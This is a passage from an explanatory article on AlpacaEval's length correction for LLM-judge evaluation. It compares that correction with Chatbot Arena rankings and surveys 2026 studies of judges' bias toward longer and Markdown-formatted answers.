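### Closer to human votes, less sensitive to length

The correction brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, which is based on human votes. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when the rankings are identical, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. The increase is not quite significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.07).

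Sensitivity to the request for concise or detailed answers, measured as the standard deviation of a model's three win rates divided by their average, fell from 25% to 10%. The improvement is less impressive for weaker models when measured by the plain range. GPT-3.5 Turbo's range widened from 5.4 to 6.2 points because its corrected win rates are about twice as high. In log-odds, a fairer scale for low win rates, its range shrank by about a third. Some sensitivity should remain, since a very concise answer may leave out something the user needed.

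Correcting for length changed the leaderboard most between closed models with short answers and open models with long ones. OpenAI's gpt-4-0613, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Snorkel's tuned version of the open Mistral model, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, so its 19-point lead over gpt-4-0613 disappeared. Dubois and colleagues think this fits the idea that open models had benefited, by design or not, from the judge's bias toward long answers.

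They also tried simpler corrections. Dividing the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference gave a correlation of 0.96 and a sensitivity of 15%, and it was harder to exploit by cutting answers short. Averaging the win rate on instructions with longer answers and the win rate on those with shorter answers gave a correlation of 0.95 and the same sensitivity, but cutting answers short raised the score by 40.8 points. This second method fails when either group contains only a few answers.

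The 0.98 comes from models of very different ability, which are easy to rank. Among 20 top models, LMSYS (2024) found a correlation of 0.908 for the corrected AlpacaEval, compared with 0.913 for MT-Bench and 0.941 for Arena-Hard, its own new benchmark. LMSYS had an interest in Arena-Hard doing well, but one would expect a lower correlation among models of similar ability.

### People like longer answers too

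AlpacaEval originally did not correct for length because people showed a similar preference for longer answers. Its documentation gives figures for the first version of the benchmark. The middle column covers pairs in which one answer was more than 30 characters longer than the other.

| Who chose | Picked the longer answer | Agreed with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with AlpacaEval's prompt | 68% | 69.2% |
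| GPT-4 with LMSYS's prompt | 74% | 65.3% |
| One person | 64% | 65.7% |
| ChatGPT | 59% | 57.3% |
| A rule that always picks the longer answer | 100% | 62.2% |

GPT-4 with AlpacaEval's prompt favoured longer answers only slightly more than people did. A rule that uses only length predicted the majority's choice almost as well as a person could, and better than ChatGPT. If people want fuller answers, a judge that prefers them reflects their preferences, and correcting for length makes it a worse judge.

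The creators reply that the human preference for longer answers may come from how they collected the votes. The voters were paid crowd workers, who often favoured style over factual accuracy, and it takes less effort to see that an answer is long than to check it. Dubois and colleagues add that length is a useful sign of quality only until developers start to optimise for it. Developers can make a model wordier without making it more helpful.

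The best evidence for the correction is that it raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena. If the judge's preference for length had simply matched what users want, removing it should have moved the ranking away from their votes. The correlation is based only on the order of the models, so it doesn't show whether the correction is right for individual answers. Dubois and colleagues accept that surface features may sway Arena users too.

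*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises a 2024 analysis which concluded that longer answers win mainly because they carry more information. In the answer about the basil plant, a paragraph on pruning could be padding for one reader and the most useful part for another. The corrected win rate treats both cases alike because it compares the models as if their answers were equally long. A researcher who wants to know which model's answers users would prefer should report the raw rate as well.

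### Padding and natural length in newer tests

Recent studies disagree about how much judges still favour length, partly because they measure different things. Soumik (2026), which shares the title *Judging the Judges* with the study by Shi and colleagues, tested five judges on 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An impartial judge was expected to declare a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. The last column gives the equivalent score for answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, against plain prose with the same content.

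| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six verdicts and could be chance. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, and every judge preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude therefore seem able to tell padding from missing content. Formatting is a larger problem for most of these judges, and swapping does not remove it either, because the formatting moves with the text. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time.

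Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, report that length bias has almost disappeared. They tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found correlations between length difference and verdict below 0.011 for all of them. These figures are oddly small, because with about 2,400 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of around 0.02 for a judge that ignored length. Some step in the calculation may be cancelling the effect. The researchers warn that one prompt and one measure don't show that the bias is solved.

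The results are very different when differences in length arise naturally. In the medical comparison by Ansari and colleagues, where eight current models ranked eight answers to each question, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better (95% interval 1.20 to 1.43). In a second set, of longer medical conversations, the improvement was between 1.66 and 3.00 places. The researchers compared answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, and allowed for each answer's author and position. But they couldn't hold the content fixed, and a longer medical answer may well cover a risk that a shorter one leaves out.

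*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) also found that judges based on Gemma and Qwen strongly preferred longer answers to scientific questions. Skywork, a model trained specifically to score answers, had almost no such preference. A variant of the test designed to reduce the effect of length left at least 97% of the verdicts unchanged.

These results are compatible if current judges often don't rate an answer higher for repeating itself but still favour answers that cover more. A padding test will then find little bias in some judges, while a comparison of ordinary answers will find a strong link between length and the judges' preferences. Neither test shows how much of that link exists because longer answers are better.

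### AlpacaEval in 2026

Researchers still use AlpacaEval, especially to test training methods. *AdaDPO* (2026) compared a new way of training on preferences with DPO, the standard method it modifies, under 16 settings. The new method won under 13 of them by the corrected win rate but only 9 by the raw one, so the correction made it look considerably better. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) applied the same kind of regression to translations. The corrected and raw rates agreed within one or two points, perhaps because two translations of one text can't differ much in length. The researchers estimated that a comparison needs about 400 items.

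*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) points out that the length correction changes a model's overall score but not the individual verdicts. It therefore doesn't help a developer who trains a model on those verdicts. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer than a comparison model's and scored poorly on AlpacaEval. The researchers think that the model learned the judge's preference for longer answers and that the benchmark's correction penalised it for their length.

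*Pinned and Still Unstable* also reran AlpacaEval comparisons with three newer judges. All three preferred Qwen3-Next-80B, which wrote longer answers, to the larger Qwen3-235B, and correcting for length did not change this. Claude Haiku preferred Flash-Lite to Flash when the comparison used only answers of similar length, but correcting for length by regression reversed that order.

Other benchmarks have also adopted length adjustments. Arena-Hard's second version has a built-in length term that adjusts the ranking without changing the judge's verdicts. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), the adjustment lowered one trained model's score on hard prompts from 20.4 to 17.3.

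AlpacaEval's official leaderboard was last updated on 27 December 2024, according to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software company's glossary page, so it includes none of the leading models of 2026. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, still count AlpacaEval among the most prominent benchmarks of its kind, but they warn that results go out of date when a company changes or retires a closed judge. Their software runs AlpacaEval's instructions with any judge the researcher chooses. They also tested AlpacaEval's judging prompt with GPT-5.4 nano on 100 recent Arena instructions and 20 frequently compared models. The rank correlation with human votes was 0.73 (interval 0.37 to 0.91). That is far below 0.98, but the sample was small and the models were strong and close together. A new AlpacaEval score is comparable with an old one only if the judge, the prompt and the baseline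 are the same.
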